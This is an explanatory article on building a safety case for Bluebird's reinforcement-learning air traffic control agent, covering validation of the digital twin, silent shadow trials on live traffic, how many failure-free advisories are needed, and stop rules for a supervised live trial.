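Keane and colleagues have drafted an assurance case for Bluebird's digital twin. It works like a safety case, but its top claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. Four arguments support this claim. The first compares the stored data with the real world, the second compares the twin's replay of past traffic with the stored data, and the third compares predicted paths with the replay. An error in the stored data can therefore pass through the second and third comparisons undetected. The fourth argument covers how the twin connects to the agents, measures their performance and shows their plans.

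For the exam, the twin has to match the simulator at NATS's training college. The team took the instructions that trainees had given there, issued them at the same moments in the twin, and compared where the aircraft went. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically, below which an error was unlikely to change the conflicts.

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs compared | Aircraft within the limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
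|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100 percent | 0.25 miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9 percent | 0.26 miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1 percent | 0.17 miles | 37 feet |

The average errors are small, and the team checked the remaining aircraft by hand. Average errors were also far below the limits in all 31 practice exercises. The limits are fairly generous, because two aircraft that are each 2.5 miles out of place in opposite directions can change the distance between them by 5 miles, which is the separation minimum.

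A twin that matches the college simulator may still not match real aircraft. To test that, Pepper and colleagues used the week of traffic from July 2019 in which their model predicted descents better than BADA. That test was easier for the model than live traffic would be. The week came from the same three months as the training data, so at best it shows how the model performs in familiar conditions. The test also used a historical reconstruction of the wind, whereas a live system has only a forecast.

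A simulator for safety tests also has to reproduce the variety of real flights, including slow climbs. Keane and colleagues compared how long real and simulated Boeing 737-800s took to finish descending. The share of aircraft that had finished by a given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points between the two sets. On another measure, the simulated times would have to shift by 31.8 seconds on average to match the real ones. The team used visual similarity and improvements on their own model as a starting point for judging these results, but set no pass mark, so this part of the case can't yet fail.

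Simulating rare events requires made-up traffic. The twin can use a large language model, such as GPT-5, to write scenarios from a short description. After a program flagged its mistakes, GPT-5 met all the team's basic targets, such as the number of aircraft and routes. But automatic checks work less well for complicated requests, such as two aircraft in line with a third crossing their path, so controllers would have to judge those scenarios. People still have to set up radio failures and cabin decompressions manually.

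An agent that trains in the twin may also learn the twin's faults. If simulated aircraft descend more regularly than real ones, the agent can learn to leave too little room, and a test in the same twin won't reveal the problem. Keane and colleagues ask whether the twin and an agent can be assured separately. They also say they don't yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use.

### Running silently on live traffic

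Advisory software can be tested outside the simulator in a shadow trial, where it runs on live data but controllers don't see its advice. Bluebird aims to run what it calls the world's first live shadow trial of a sector, and its researchers have access to a live data feed. Keane and colleagues reported in 2026 that they were still developing the digital twin's ability to handle that feed.

Silent running is a very good way to test the data. Engineers can check whether messages arrive within the six seconds between radar updates, whether any feed is falling behind, and whether the live values match the archive for the same period. They can also find errors that have been corrected in the archive. For instance, controllers' systems sometimes record "descend when ready" as "descend now". The Bluebird team corrects old records by using radar to see when each aircraft began descending. A live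 system has to give its advice before the descent begins, so it can't make the same correction.

Judging the advice itself is harder. Suppose the silent software advises turning B left 10 degrees, but the real controller resolves the conflict by turning A right 20 degrees. An engineer who combines B's advised turn with A's recorded path will find that the aircraft pass 3.0 miles apart, and will mark good advice as unsafe. To judge the advice fairly, the engineer has to simulate A without the controller's turn, so the result again depends on the twin, though only for the next ten minutes or so.

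A shadow trial also makes the software's task easier, because human controllers manage the traffic and the software never has to deal with the effects of its own clearances. An agent that tends to leave aircraft on open-ended headings will start each new problem in a sector that a controller has already put in order. And since no controller sees the advice, the trial can't show whether controllers would catch bad advisories.

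### How many advisories are enough

A shadow trial can collect large numbers of advisories, and a safety case needs them. Suppose the true chance of an unsafe advisory is p. The chance of seeing none in n independent advisories is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below a certain value with 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5 percent at that value:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

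For one in 10,000, n is 29,956, or about 30,000 advisories without a single failure.

| Claimed rate of unsafe advice | Failure-free advisories needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A quick approximation is three divided by the rate. If one failure turns up, the requirement for one in 10,000 rises to about 47,000.

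By this standard, three exam exercises are a very small sample. If each included 50 clearances and all 150 were safe, they would support a rate of unsafe clearances below about one in 50.

At 20,000 advisories a month, a centre would take six weeks to collect 30,000. The twin can simulate London's en-route airspace about ten times faster than real time, so it would need four or five days to produce the same number. Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird at NATS, told Aerospace America that with the twin in place, testing and validating agents can take "a matter of months", which seems believable for the simulated part.

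The word "independent" is the difficult one. If software repeats "climb B" every few seconds until the controller responds, those repeats count as one test. A stopped wind feed can spoil every turn advised that night, so for that fault the centre should count nights. Six weeks is about 45 nights. Even if the feed works on all of them, it could still be failing on one night in 16:

1 − 0.05^(1/45) = 0.064

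The 30,000 advisories can be good evidence that random errors are rare, but they are poor evidence of how the system behaves when the feed stops. The centre would learn more about that by deliberately stopping the feed in a simulator.

Somebody also has to mark the advisories, and 30,000 would take 500 hours at one minute each. The twin automatically measures "technical safety" by checking, with generous allowances for uncertainty, whether aircraft would stay apart without further instructions. This is close to what the instructors look for, but a centre would first have to compare the measure's results with the instructors' marks. If the measure detected only 80 percent of unsafe advisories, the centre would need about 37,400 advisories with no fault found instead of 30,000.

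Stricter targets quickly become impractical to test. In the earlier example, a centre that tolerated one accepted unsafe advisory a year needed software that gave fewer than one unsafe advisory in 24,000, assuming that controllers missed one in ten. To support that claim, the software must give about 72,000 advisories without a failure, which takes nearly four months. If controllers miss nine in ten, the target is one in 216,000 and the test takes 32 months. A retrained network may have to repeat the whole test.

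### A supervised trial and its stop rules

Eventually a controller has to use the system's advice with real aircraft. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the Turing Institute's case study, describes how a live trial might work in one London sector. The agent would recommend headings and levels. The controller would make the decisions, give every clearance by radio and remain responsible for it. A safety officer and observers from the regulator would watch, and the system would record every recommendation and response. The digital twin would run alongside as a further check.

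The trial is hypothetical, and no published result supports its premise that the agent has passed Machine Basic Training. The case study later raises the question of whether the learning agent should take that exam at all, so the case study is not evidence that the agent is ready.

It does raise the right practical questions, including who may stop the trial and for what reason. It gives an oversight board the job of setting the rules for starting and stopping, and acknowledges that nobody has a precedent to follow. These rules are an illustration of what a board could write:

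| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Start | The agent is satisfactory in all four exam subjects, on exercises its developers haven't seen comments on |
| Start | Silent running has produced 3,000 independent advisories with none unsafe |
| Start | Controllers in simulations have caught planted errors as often as the safety case assumes |
| Pause | Engineers find a third unsafe advisory within any block of 500 |
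| Stop at once | Aircraft lose separation after a controller accepts advice, or the controller or safety officer asks to stop |

A strict pause rule will sometimes stop good software by chance. If one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe, the probability that a block of 500 contains three or more unsafe ones is about 1.4 percent. If one in 100 is unsafe, the probability is about 88 percent. The rule therefore distinguishes the two cases quite well, provided engineers promptly replay each day's advice, including advice the controller refused.

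The board should write the rules before the trial begins. The FAA began testing SMART around Washington in what FedScoop calls a limited mode, and planned to add to it while testing continued. SMART advises on traffic flow, and FedScoop reports that its purpose is to reduce delays rather than improve safety. A trial of advice on separation would have less room to add to the system during testing.

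The safety officer makes the trial safer but its results harder to use as evidence. If the officer points out C just as the controller is about to accept the climb, the log may show a correct refusal, even though no officer would be there in later service. The record should therefore show who noticed the problem first. Starting in quiet traffic has a similar drawback, because good results from a month at 15 aircraft an hour don't support a claim about how the system would perform at 40 an hour.

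A live trial is also a slow way to measure how often controllers miss bad advice, because nobody can deliberately introduce errors when real aircraft are involved. If one advisory in 1,000 is unsafe and the sector receives 100 a day, it would take 600 days to collect the 60 unsafe advisories needed to show that controllers miss fewer than one in 20. By then the controllers' habits would have changed, and the manufacturer would probably have replaced the program.
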